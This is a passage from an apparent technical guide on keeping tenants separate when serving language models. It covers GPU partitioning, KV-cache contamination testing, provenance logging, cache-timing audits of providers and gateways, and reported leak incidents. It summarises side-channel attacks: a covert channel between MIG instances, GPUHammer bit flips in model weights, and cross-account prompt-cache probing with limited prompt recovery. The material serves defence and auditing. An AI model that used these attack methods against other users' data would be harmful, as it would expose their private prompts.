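NVIDIA GPUs can run several engines in separate processes, and the operator can choose how strictly to divide the hardware between them. This choice affects which processes have to wait for others and which can use another's memory.

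With **time slicing**, processes take turns on the whole GPU. Each has its own memory addresses, so one process can't directly read another's cache. But the GPU doesn't reserve memory for each process, so one that takes too much can leave the others unable to start or grow. Only one process computes at a time, which wastes capacity during decode, when a single model rarely keeps all the computing units busy.

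**Multi-Process Service (MPS)** lets processes compute on a GPU at the same time. Since the Volta generation of 2017, each process has also had its own memory addresses under MPS. The operator can limit each process's memory and share of computing units. The processes still compete for memory bandwidth and the on-chip cache, and NVIDIA warns in its documentation that a fatal error in one can stop others that share the GPU.

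**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides a GPU's hardware into instances. Each instance has its own computing units, part of the on-chip cache, and memory with separate controllers, so a busy instance can't slow another by using up memory bandwidth. An A100 can have up to seven instances, which together use 98 of its 108 computing units and leave about 9% idle.

The sizes are also inflexible. On an 80 GB A100, the smallest instance has 10 GB, too little for the 16 GB of weights in the 8-billion-parameter example. A 20 GB instance would hold the weights but leave only 4 GB, less than the 6 GB of working space assumed earlier. Two 40 GB instances would work. Each would have about 18 GB left for cached state, enough for 137,000 tokens, but neither could use the other's unused memory.

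| Method | What it divides | What stays shared | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Time | All computing units in turn, memory capacity, on-chip cache | Waiting for a turn; idle units during each turn |
| MPS | Computing units, if the operator sets limits | Memory bandwidth, on-chip cache, some errors; memory capacity unless limited | Little overhead, but processes slow each other |
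| MIG | Computing units, on-chip cache, memory and its controllers | Connection to the host, power, part of the address-lookup hardware | About 9% of units unused on an A100; fixed sizes |
| Whole accelerator | The complete GPU | Host, network, external store | Idle hardware when traffic is low |

MIG gives the most predictable speed when two versions share one GPU during a rolling update. An operator who mainly wants to use idle capacity would choose MPS, but a crash in the new version may then crash the old one too, which makes MPS poorly suited to trials of untested software.

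None of the four methods would have prevented the leak at Cloudflare, because it happened between requests to one model. A partition around that model's engine would have had all of those requests inside it.

### Leaks and bit flips across the divisions

MIG does not fully separate instances. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) showed in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that instances share the last level of the hardware that translates memory addresses. A program in one instance can fill this level or leave it alone, and a program in another can detect the difference in its own access times. The researchers used this to send data between instances on a commercial cloud platform at up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy.

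That is a covert channel, which needs a cooperating program on each side. An attacker could use it to smuggle data out of an instance where they already run code. It doesn't let anyone read a neighbour's prompts directly, so for most providers it is a smaller risk than an incomplete cache key.

A neighbour may also be able to change memory it has no permission to write to. A Rowhammer attack reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in adjacent rows flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with GDDR6 memory, producing eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested.

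A single bit flip can ruin a model. In 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Flips of this kind cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80% to 0.1%. The experiments didn't include a language model, but language models store their weights in similar formats.

The attack works only under narrow conditions. The attacker has to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim, which time slicing allows, and get the victim's weights placed in a vulnerable row. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, has to be off, as it is by default on the A6000. The team found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Turning error correction on slowed inference by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory.

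GPUHammer exposes a limitation of identifying model versions by a hash of their weights. The engine normally computes the hash when it loads the model, so if a bit flips later, the worker still reports the old hash although its weights have changed. Error correction is the practical remedy, and periodically rehashing the copy in GPU memory would reveal changes that it missed.

### Confidential computing stops at the engine

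In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory or blocks access to it, so that neither the cloud company's staff nor the host's operating system can read it. With NVIDIA's H100, this protection extends to the GPU, and data is encrypted as it moves between the CPU and GPU. The hardware also signs an attestation, a statement of which software it has started, which a customer can check before sending a prompt.

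None of this separates tenants inside one engine. The engine has to process unencrypted tokens, and it manages one pool of pages for everyone it serves. If it reads a page left by another customer, the hardware allows the read because a permitted program is reading its own memory. Even with the fault, an attestation would have confirmed that Cloudflare was running SGLang.

In November 2026, an intruder broke into one inference server at NEAR AI, which sells access to models inside protected environments. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run their own code on the server. On 8 November, they could have observed requests in progress there, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

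The intruder also reached other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users, along with the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older deployment outside the protected environment. Logs exposed the access keys of two customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from its private chat service. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the company paused access to its cloud service during the investigation.

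This attack confirms that whoever controls the engine can see every prompt it is processing. Because it was deliberate, it doesn't show how often engines mix up pages and confuse requests by accident. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project after the October releases that fixed the page faults, so an operator can't assume that those releases also fix this one.

A customer who needs protection from both the operator and other customers needs a protected environment with its own engine, and the operator has to provide another copy of the weights for each such customer.

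## Testing for contamination before release

Most of the faults described above produced a normal-looking answer and no error message, so an operator has to look for them deliberately. A sensible first step is to test the cache keys, which takes little effort. The operator can then compare answers with a clean run, search for planted text, and repeat both checks under the conditions where engines tend to fail.

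### Comparing cache keys with cached tensors

If a cache key leaves out a value, the fault recurs whenever two requests match in everything the key does contain. An operator can therefore find it without sampling large amounts of traffic. Song and colleagues do this with a differential omission test. They hold the tokens x fixed and change one setting, which turns configuration c into c′. The test reports an omission if

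KV(x, c) ≠ KV(x, c′) and Key(x, c) = Key(x, c′)

Such a result violates the first of the two conditions for a safe key. To test the second, the tester changes the salt and reports an omission if two requests that must not share state still have the same key.

The team ran the test in two ways. On a CPU with 32-bit numbers, two runs of the same configuration give identical tensors, so any difference must come from the changed setting. When the key was made from the tokens alone, the test flagged all five settings tried: the adapter, the salt, the weight precision, the weight version and the rotary base (a constant the model uses to encode token positions).

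The other version of the test runs inside a serving engine. Two workers that differed in one setting wrote the same documents to a shared store, and a checker looked for collisions, meaning pages with the same key but different contents. When the key left out the weight version, 42 of 45 pages collided. All 45 collided when it left out the number format, and 42 of 43 collided when it left out the adapter. In each case, restoring the missing value to the key eliminated the collisions.

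On a GPU, this version of the test needs a control, because rounding can change a page's contents between two runs of the same configuration. The control is to write the documents twice with identical settings and measure how often the pages differ. A store that ignores a second write under an existing key would hide the collision, so giving each worker its own empty store and comparing the two stores afterwards is safer.

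The test can find a setting missing from the key only if someone has listed that setting as a candidate. Song and colleagues deliberately left the rotary base out of their otherwise complete key, and the test caught the omission because the rotary base was on their list. An operator can compile such a list from the engine's launch options, the model's configuration file and the fields of a request, and should review it at every engine upgrade. The result also depends on the values tested for each setting, since two adapters with different names can pass even if the key would fail to separate two adapters with the same name.

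### Comparing answers with an isolated reference

To see what a shared store does to actual answers, the tester compares them with an isolated reference. In their SGLang tests, Song and colleagues ran each case in five phases, with a new server process for each:

1. The worker under test answers the prompts with no store, which gives the reference.
2. A worker with a different configuration fills the store.
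3. The worker under test answers the same prompts with access to that store.
4. It saves its own state.
5. It answers again, using its own saved state.

Phase 3 passes only if the worker loads no tokens from the other configuration and completes an answer that matches the reference. Phase 5 confirms that the store works, since a broken connection to it would otherwise look like perfect separation.

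The tester also needs a reliable count of tokens loaded from the cache. In the vLLM forum thread *(Possible bug) --enable-prompt-tokens-details not working?* (2026), a user found that the response field for cached tokens stayed empty even with the option that should fill it, and the reply called this a known bug. An empty field therefore doesn't prove that nothing came from the cache. The engine's internal counter or the store's log is better evidence.

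Each test should start with an empty store. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, a worker loaded 16 tokens that looked like another configuration's state. When they repeated one such case with a fresh store, the worker loaded none, so the tokens had probably come from its own earlier requests.

### Measuring the noise first

Batch size can change the wording of an answer even when there is no contamination, so a simple comparison with the reference will raise false alarms. To find out how many to expect, the tester can compare two clean runs of the same configuration with the store off, the first with requests sent one at a time and the second under normal load.

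Gond and colleagues took a similar approach, running 350 requests one at a time to get reference outputs. In most of the requests that diverged under load, almost all the tokens after the first different one also differed. The share of differing tokens is therefore a poor measure of the problem, and it is more useful to record how many answers differ and where each first departs from the reference.

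The clean runs should use the same hardware and number format as the live service. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which includes tests on two and four GPUs, the probability of the most likely token varied about 5 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16. The paper also notes that a changed word often leaves an answer just as correct.

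Estimates of the noise vary widely, so an operator can't safely rely on a figure from someone else's system. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds differed at only a few token positions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

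Suppose two clean runs give different final answers to 2.5% of questions, as in the load test on school mathematics described earlier. A 200-question test would then average five changed answers, and would have ten or more about 3% of the time. Ten changes would be a reason to investigate, but six would be normal.

Cached and uncached answers can also differ for harmless reasons. In *Inconsistent Output*, the vLLM user ericshijian reported that the first response to a repeated prompt differed from all the later ones, which agreed with each other. Valid cache hits from the second request onwards could explain this, because they change the order of floating-point additions. Answers that use cached state should therefore be compared with the answers from phase 5, which also use it.

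Cached tensors are probably less noisy than generated text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size had little effect on a model's internal values for the prompt tokens. This is another reason to run the omission test before comparing answers.

### Telling a fault from rounding

If the differences exceed the measured noise, the tester can rule out causes one at a time. One example is a proposed vLLM fix by parasol-aser, in *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism (#39589)*. The bug it addresses made simultaneous requests with prompts of different lengths produce up to seven different outputs in 20 runs. Batch-invariant mode didn't help, which makes rounding an unlikely cause. The problem also appeared with prefix caching off, so a wrong cache key couldn't explain it.

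The remaining possible cause was the table that records which memory blocks belong to each request. The proposed fix clears the unused end of each row, where old entries may remain. That fix was still open in June 2026, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Sometimes the measurement is wrong. factnn (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching (issue #42019)*, describes a vLLM bug that made the reported probabilities for prompt tokens depend on the order of the requests. According to factnn, the engine never filled in the values for tokens that came from the cache, so it returned whatever that memory already contained. A tester who relied on those probabilities would have seen a difference even if the cached keys and values were correct.

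### Testing whether the harm is more than chance

When the questions have known answers, the exact McNemar test shows whether a loss of accuracy could be chance. The opposite-rule adapters from the section on cache keys gave these results on 100 reviews:

| | Right with the other adapter's state | Wrong with the other adapter's state |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 62 | 32 |
| **Wrong alone** | 2 | 4 |

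The test uses only the 34 answers that changed. If the other adapter's state made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 2 is

p = 2 × [C(34,0) + C(34,1) + C(34,2)] / 2³⁴ = 2 × (1 + 34 + 561) / 17,179,869,184 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸

Here C(34,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 34 changes went the less common way. The factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the opposite direction.

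A small test can easily miss real harm. Even if every change is from right to wrong, five changes give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031, so a test with fewer than six changes can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

McNemar's test also measures only whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update described earlier, old state made 13 correct answers wrong and 24 wrong answers correct. That difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.10), even though 37 of 192 answers changed between right and wrong. An operator who wants to know whether versions are affecting each other should also compare the total number of changes with the noise.

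### How a falling evaluation score exposed a cache fault

Running an ordinary evaluation with the cache on and then off can reveal a cache problem. In vLLM issue 5543, hibukipanim (2024), in *[Bug]: prefix-caching* reported that in version 0.5.0.post1, internal evaluation scores fell significantly when prefix caching was on. The user suspected a "dirty cache", meaning the engine was reusing state that was no longer valid.

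To reproduce the problem, hibukipanim started two servers with the same 1.1-billion-parameter model, one with prefix caching and one without, and ran a short script against them. Because only the cache setting differed, the comparison was much stronger evidence than a falling score alone. It still didn't identify the cause, because one can't tell from a drop in score whose state a request used or whether rounding contributed.

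The vLLM project has since added a similar check to its automated tests for one part of its software. The check, introduced by ricky-chaoju (2026), in *[Paged KV] Enable prefix caching on the unified paged path*, sends identical prompts twice with prefix caching on and requires the second set of outputs to match a stored reference made with the cache off. This tests whether valid reuse works, but it can't detect state from another version or adapter because both rounds use the same model.

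An operator can extend the test by giving the second round to a different version. The evaluation should include questions on which the versions disagree, because earlier experiments showed little harm where they agreed. The operator should also run it in both directions, since each version can receive the other's state.

### Planting marker strings

Evaluation scores are unlikely to reveal rare disclosures of another tenant's text. To detect these, the tester can put unique strings into one deployment's prompts and search for them in the outputs of every other deployment.

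A random string of 16 hexadecimal digits has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so another deployment is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance. If every request has its own string, a match also identifies the request it came from. The tester should use invented text rather than customer data. The tester should also make sure that the string cannot pass between deployments through a log, search index or test script.

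Leaked state may cover only part of a prompt, so the marker string should appear many times in it. In a 20,000-token prompt with 16-token pages, a single short marker would occupy only one or two of the 1,250 pages. Prompts sent to the other deployments can ask the model to list every code in its context, which makes it more likely to repeat a leaked one. The search should also accept fragments, because the model may copy only part of the string.

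Markers in prompts can't reveal contamination that occurs when an incomplete cache key lets one adapter load another's cached state. The two prompts begin with the same tokens, so no foreign text enters the second request. To detect this contamination, the operator can train a test adapter to end its answers with a unique word and check whether that word appears in another adapter's answers.

A unique word is easier to interpret than an ordinary label as a sign of contamination. In the tests by Song and colleagues with a 32-billion-parameter model, 17 of 300 answers carried the other version's label. But the model gave about 13 wrong answers even when run on its own, and because there were only two possible labels, each of those errors also matched the other version's answer. The model would almost never produce a rare word by mistake. The wrong state may not always make the model produce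 the word, so the tester should still check the count of loaded tokens.

### How many requests to send

If a fraction p of requests shows detectable contamination, the chance of finding at least one case in n independent requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to 3/p.

| Rate of detectable contamination | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one detection |
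|---|---|
| 1.5% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Song and colleagues measured two rates of wrong reuse in their constructed traffic by counting tokens loaded from the store, and the 1.5% is the lower of the two. A tester who relies on markers in the output will detect fewer cases, because a contaminated answer may not repeat the marker. If only one in ten does, the detectable rate falls from 1.5% to 0.15% and the tester needs about 2,000 requests.

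The formula also assumes that requests are independent. For the initial rate of 0.8% in Anthropic's routing fault, the formula gives 373 requests. But that router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so 373 messages in one conversation would count as little more than one observation. The tester would need 373 separate conversations, preferably from different accounts.

If 199 independent requests show no contamination, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of detectable contamination under those conditions is below about 1.5%. But on a service with ten million requests a day, a fault that affects only one in 100,000 would contaminate about 100 answers daily. Cloudflare notes that at its volume "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly". Ruling out a rate that low with the same confidence would take about three billion clean test requests. Few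 operators can send that many, so for the rarest faults they have to rely on checks inside the engine.

A clean result also covers only the conditions the tester created. Testing with a million short prompts could have missed the fault behind Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 leak, but a single prompt too long for the prefill servers might have exposed it. Choosing the right conditions is therefore often more useful than sending more requests.

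### Creating the conditions in which leaks occur

The tester should repeat the comparisons and marker searches in situations where an engine has to reject work, release memory or change weights.

| Condition | How to create it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Over-length prompts | Send prompts just below and above every memory and context limit | A correct answer or a clear error |
| Cancelled requests | Disconnect at different moments, then send other requests at once | No markers from the cancelled request in later answers |
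| Full caches | Send more distinct prefixes than the cache can hold, then return to the first ones | Correct answers after eviction and recomputation |
| Restarts | Fill the store with one version, then start a worker with another | No tokens loaded from the old version |
| Adapters replaced in place | Put new weights in the same file under the same name | No tokens loaded from the old adapter |
| Mixed prompt lengths | Send short and long prompts simultaneously in different orders | Answers that match the reference within the measured noise |

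Cloudflare's original limits were 681,280 tokens on the prefill servers and 1,048,576 in the context window. Suitable tests would use prompts just below and just above each limit, at about 680,000, 683,000, 1,048,000 and 1,050,000 tokens, with facts at the beginning, middle and end that the model has to repeat. The two middle lengths matter most because they fall within the advertised window but exceed what the prefill pool could hold. The shortest prompt checks that ordinary long prompts still work, and the longest checks that the service rejects prompts beyond its advertised window.

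To catch a late write, the tester has to cancel requests at many different points, because a fixed delay might miss the vulnerable moment every time. The tester can send a long prompt full of markers, cancel it after a random delay, and immediately send several short requests that are likely to receive the released pages.

Full caches are easier to test with an artificially small memory pool, because evictions then happen within seconds and without production levels of traffic. The pool should still have enough memory for normal requests to finish. The operator should also repeat at least part of the test with the real settings, since shrinking two pools may hide a mismatch between them.

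The tests also have to check the content of answers, which Cloudflare's pre-launch tests didn't do. A useful test prompt has an answer that depends on the prompt's text, such as a code placed near the end of the prompt. If the reply contains a different code, the test fails even if the server reports success. Every request needs a time limit, in case a mismatched load never finishes.

These tests can include checks that the operator considers too slow for live traffic, such as SGLang's transfer checksum, for which Cornelißen gives the launch option `--disaggregation-enable-kv-checksum`. The tests should run both with and without the check, because its extra work can change the timing enough to hide the fault.

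## Detecting and investigating contamination in live services

Tests before release can't reproduce every combination of prompts, load and cancelled requests that a live service handles, so operators also need records to detect contamination as it happens and trace it afterwards. Customers can't see those records, but they can test for some kinds of sharing from outside.

### Recording where reused state came from

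A worker should store the provenance digest described earlier with each block of cached state. When a later request looks up the block, the worker should check the digest, as QuillCache does. If the block's digest differs from the request's, the worker discards the block, computes those tokens itself and sends an alert. Correct keys never produce a mismatch, so a single alert justifies an investigation.

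The comparison can't catch a difference in a setting that the digest leaves out. It also covers only blocks that a request finds through a cache lookup, so it would probably have missed Cloudflare's leak, where the server read pages it had reserved for the request.

The operator also needs a record of each response:

| What to record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Request ID, start and end times, any cancellation or retry | Which requests were in progress together |
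| Tenant and salt group | Whose state the request was allowed to load |
| Hashes of the weights and adapter, engine release, worker | Which version produced the answer |
| Cached tokens from the worker and from the external store, with the ID of the request that created each block | Where the reused state came from |
| Memory pages assigned to the request | Which request held those pages before |
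| Fingerprints of the prompt and answer | Whether a leaked passage matches another request |

### Matching leaked text without keeping every prompt

When a customer reports receiving a stranger's text, the investigator has to find out whether another request contained it. A complete archive of prompts would make this easy, but an intruder could steal the private text in it. In the NEAR AI break-in, for example, logs exposed two customers' access keys.

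Instead, the operator can store fingerprints, which are keyed hashes of short runs of words. A 1,000-word prompt contains 993 overlapping runs of eight words. The operator computes HMAC(secret, run) for each run and keeps only the results divisible by 8, which leaves about 124. At 8 bytes each, these hashes take up about 1 KB.

Suppose a customer later reports a 40-word passage. The investigator hashes its 33 runs in the same way and looks them up. If the model copied the passage word for word, about four of the runs should be in the log. The chance that the log contains none of them is (7/8)³³, or about 1.2%.

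The hashes need a secret because someone who stole the log could otherwise test guesses, such as a known sentence with every possible account number. The operator should store the secret separately from the log and delete old fingerprints on a fixed schedule. The method doesn't work if the model paraphrased the leaked text, and common phrases will match many unrelated requests.

### Why quality scores reveal only large faults

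Cached-token counts can reveal a fault before any customer complains. The operator should investigate if:

- a version loads tokens from the external store before any of its own workers has saved state there;
- a new tenant's first request loads more tokens than the public instructions contain;
- reuse through the store falls to zero after an upgrade, which suggests that lookups and writes now use different keys.

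These counts are useful only if the operator keeps them separately for each version, adapter and tenant. An average over the whole fleet can stay normal while one small tenant receives another tenant's state.

Quality scores are much less sensitive. Suppose the operator sends each version 200 test questions an hour, and a healthy version answers 94% correctly, or 188. The count of correct answers typically varies by about 3.4 through chance. If every request loaded another adapter's state and accuracy fell to 64%, as in the opposite-rule test by Song and colleagues, the count would drop to 128 and the operator would notice within the hour.

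If only 1.5% of requests loaded the wrong state, accuracy would fall by 0.45 percentage points, which is less than one additional wrong answer an hour. The operator would need about 25,000 questions, or five days of testing, before a drop that small reached three standard errors. Continuous evaluation can therefore catch a badly broken version, but finding rare contamination requires provenance checks.

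### A timing audit of 17 providers

An outsider can't read provenance records but can measure response times. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a statistical test of whether a provider shares cached prompts between customers. They used two accounts, which they called the victim and the attacker:

1. The attacker sends a random prompt of 5,000 letters, each one token long, and measures the time to first token. No earlier prompt has the same beginning, so this is a cache miss.
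2. The victim sends a different random prompt 1, 5 or 25 times.
3. The attacker sends a prompt that shares the first 95% of the victim's prompt and measures the time again. If the accounts share a cache, this may be a hit.
4. The test repeats these steps in random order until it has 250 timings of each kind.

If D_miss and D_hit are the distributions of the two sets of times, the hypotheses are

H₀: D_hit = D_miss (no caching at this level of sharing)
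H₁: D_hit ≠ D_miss

The team compared the distributions with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of replies that arrive within time t. The test finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

With n timings of each kind, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is approximately exp(−nD²). The team required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which with 250 timings means a gap of about 0.27. For example, if 70% of the suspected hits arrived within 300 milliseconds, no more than about 43% of the misses could do so. (The team made the threshold stricter still when it ran several tests on one interface.)

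Such a strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but the test can miss occasional sharing. If only 5% of the attacker's probes hit the cache, the gap should be no more than about 0.05, and the test would need about 7,400 timings of each kind.

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at eight and cache sharing between all customers at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. At the chat models' prices, a test with 25 victim requests for each timing measurement cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

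A timing test that finds no difference doesn't prove that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek's interface reported cached tokens, confirming that the probes hit a cache, but the tests found no significant difference in response times. Caching may also show in the output. With OpenAI's embedding model, unusually fast replies differed from most slower ones by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each number of the embedding, perhaps because the cache stored its contents at lower precision.

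The team notified the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared. The audit is therefore strong evidence about late 2024 but weak evidence about the same services today. The team also tried to recover unknown prompts token by token but couldn't do so reliably.

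### Gateways that merge customers into one

Many customers reach a model through a gateway, a service that offers one interface to several providers. The gateway gives each customer a separate key, but it may forward all their requests with its own key. The provider then treats these customers as one and lets them share cached prompts.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether different accounts shared cached prompts on OpenRouter, a large gateway, between 12 November and 8 December 2025. Accounts shared no cached prompts when they accessed OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but they did at all three providers when they went through OpenRouter's default setup. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key.

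The effect varied widely between providers. At Groq, every cross-account reply that reported a cached-token count showed that most of the prompt came from cache. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of replies did, and the timing test found no significant effect (p = 0.61), which shows how easily timing can miss occasional hits. Fahey reported the finding to OpenRouter on 14 November. The company acknowledged it and asked to see the code, but did not reply after receiving an invitation.

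Switching to the customer's own key changes several things at once, including the route and the servers that handle the request. In a later preprint, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tried to isolate the cause. They read the gateways' source code, recorded what each gateway sent to the provider, and then changed one part of the customer's identity at a time. Each test used four requests and the cached-token count in each reply:

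| Request | Count if customers are separate | Count if they are merged | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A sends a new random prompt | 0 | 0 | Fills the cache |
| Customer B sends the same prompt | 0 | Positive | Shows whether B can use A's state |
| A repeats the prompt | Positive | Positive | Confirms that caching works |
| B sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 | Rules out a count that is always positive |

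Without the third request, a broken cache would look like good isolation.

The team tested five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None gives each customer a separate provider key by default. When two customers shared a key, all five gateways let the second customer read the first one's cached prompt, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. With OpenAI, the four counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 each time. Giving each customer a key from a separately isolated account stopped this on NewAPI and LiteLLM, the only two gateways where the team tried it.

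A randomised experiment at one unnamed provider gave a similar result. Two customers shared state in all five trials when they had the same account and the same cache label. They shared none in five trials with different labels or in five trials with different accounts. If changing the label or account had no effect, a difference of five to zero would have a probability of 0.008.

A customer's identity can also be lost later on the route. In one test, the first gateway kept two customers separate, but a second gateway behind it replaced both identities with its own, so they could no longer be told apart. Within Sub2API, one code path preserved the separation but another did not. An operator therefore has to test every route, including those used only for retries and fallbacks.

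Some merging of customers is hard to avoid. Anthropic allows an organisation up to 100 workspaces, so a gateway that has 5,000 customers and uses all 100 has to put an average of 50 in each. A company can't create additional OpenAI organisations without OpenAI's help.

Sun and colleagues looked at 28 popular model names on OpenRouter over one week. They found sharing between accounts on 12, which carried 33.7% of the eligible traffic. One showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four they did not test. They used only one pair of accounts, and another pair might have given different results.

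The team also used 258 requests to recover a sequence of eight unknown words on one live service, but each word came from a list of only four. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same method would need 98,370 requests. They found no live service where they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

A gateway can separate customers that share a provider account by giving each one a cache label, derived in the same way as KVGov's salts. In a test with NewAPI and OpenAI, this reduced cross-customer cache hits from three out of three to none, and each customer could still reuse their own prompts. But OpenAI provides the label to help with routing, not to control access. Fahey warns that customers with different labels could still reach the same cache server, so separate provider accounts are safer.

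Complete separation raised the modelled token cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the cost with full sharing. When only the public instructions at the start of each prompt were shared, the cost was 1.7% to 2.5% higher than with full sharing.

An operator can also use this method for monitoring. Sun and colleagues suggest planting unique text in a protected prompt to detect when it reaches the wrong group. At regular intervals, the operator can plant a new prompt and then send the same prompt from a second account that should have no access to it. A positive cached-token count would show that the separation has failed. Each check should use a new prompt because the second account's request in an earlier check could have filled the cache.

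### Testing which version an interface serves

An outsider may also want to know whether an interface runs the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the interface with answers from a trusted copy of the weights. If x and x′ are two answers from the interface, y and y′ two from the trusted copy, and s measures how similar two texts are, the difference between the two sources is

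MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)]

where E is an average and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The result is zero if both sources produce the same distribution of answers. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models differed from the weights that Meta had published.

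A mixture of versions is much harder to detect than a full replacement. If a share f of answers comes from another version, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is f times what it would be if all of them did, and its square shrinks by f². The number of answers needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1/f². When 5% of answers come from the other version, a test needs 400 times as many answers, or about 4,000 per prompt instead of the 10 that would detect a full replacement.

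*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined model substitution, including by providers that switch models at random. It found that tests using only the output text have difficulty detecting subtle substitutions, and that token probabilities give better evidence when the provider reveals them.

A tester needs far fewer requests if they know a question that only the other version answers in a particular way. If that version serves 5% of traffic, sending the question 59 times, each from a separate account or session, gives a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once.

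Tests with short prompts are poorly suited to finding contaminated caches, because the prompts may never use the external store. Even a clear difference in the answers could come from an announced update, a different number format or state from another version. An outsider testing a closed model has no trusted copy of it and can only compare the interface's current answers with its earlier ones.

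### Three cases in which users saw other people's text

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, this was caused by a bug in redis-py, the software ChatGPT's servers used to read user information from the Redis database. The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection delivered replies in order. If a server cancelled user A's request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request on that connection could then receive A's data.

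At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, a change to OpenAI's servers caused many more cancelled requests, which made it more common for one user to receive another's data over a shared connection. Usually the data had the wrong type and the recipient got an error message, but if the recipient had asked for the same kind of data, the reply looked valid. Since most of these mix-ups produced errors, an unexplained rise in errors on a shared connection can be an early sign of a leak.

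OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and at first knew only that chat titles, and perhaps the first messages of new conversations, had been exposed. Further investigation showed that payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, might also have been visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Cancelled requests can cause similar faults in a model's KV cache, although this fault did not involve it.

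The DeepSeek reports of May 2026 are much less certain. According to the Russian site vc.ru, users on Chinese social media said that DeepSeek's web version showed them the model's reasoning about other people's questions, which sometimes included personal data. To trigger this, they switched on fast mode, turned off web search and entered an unfinished version of the marker that opens the model's reasoning. DeepSeek didn't comment publicly, and vc.ru's editor couldn't reproduce the effect.

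A model given an almost empty prompt that opens a reasoning section could also invent a question and start answering it. The reports are consistent with this explanation, since nobody is known to have matched the text to a real user's prompt.

On 5 June 2026, several Claude models returned errors. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026), citing Anthropic's incident page, reports that the problem began at 15:08 UTC and that all models had recovered by 18:27. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), which copied the company's notices, shows that Anthropic had identified a problem by 15:43. The notices described errors and didn't mention a leak.

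During the disruption, some users said they had received answers to other people's prompts. 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话* (2026), a Chinese news article published two days later, describes a screenshot of Claude writing an article about sport in Colombia for a user who had asked for something else. At the time of publication, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied a leak. TechRound reported that the company was investigating.

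The most detailed discussion of the claim is *AI API security* (2026), published by the security company cside. It considers the reports consistent with a leak between customers but calls this an early interpretation. cside sells monitoring software and had no access to Anthropic's systems. A gateway or the customer's own application could also have mixed up the replies, and overload errors don't favour any one of these explanations.

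| | OpenAI, March 2023 | DeepSeek, May 2026 | Claude, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Cancelled requests left replies in shared connections | Unknown; invented text is possible | Unknown |
| How it came to light | Other users' chat titles appeared; an investigation found the payment data | Posts on social media | Posts and screenshots during a disruption |
| Duration | Nine hours for payment data; possibly some earlier cases | Unknown | Disruption of 3 hours 19 minutes; duration of any leak unknown |
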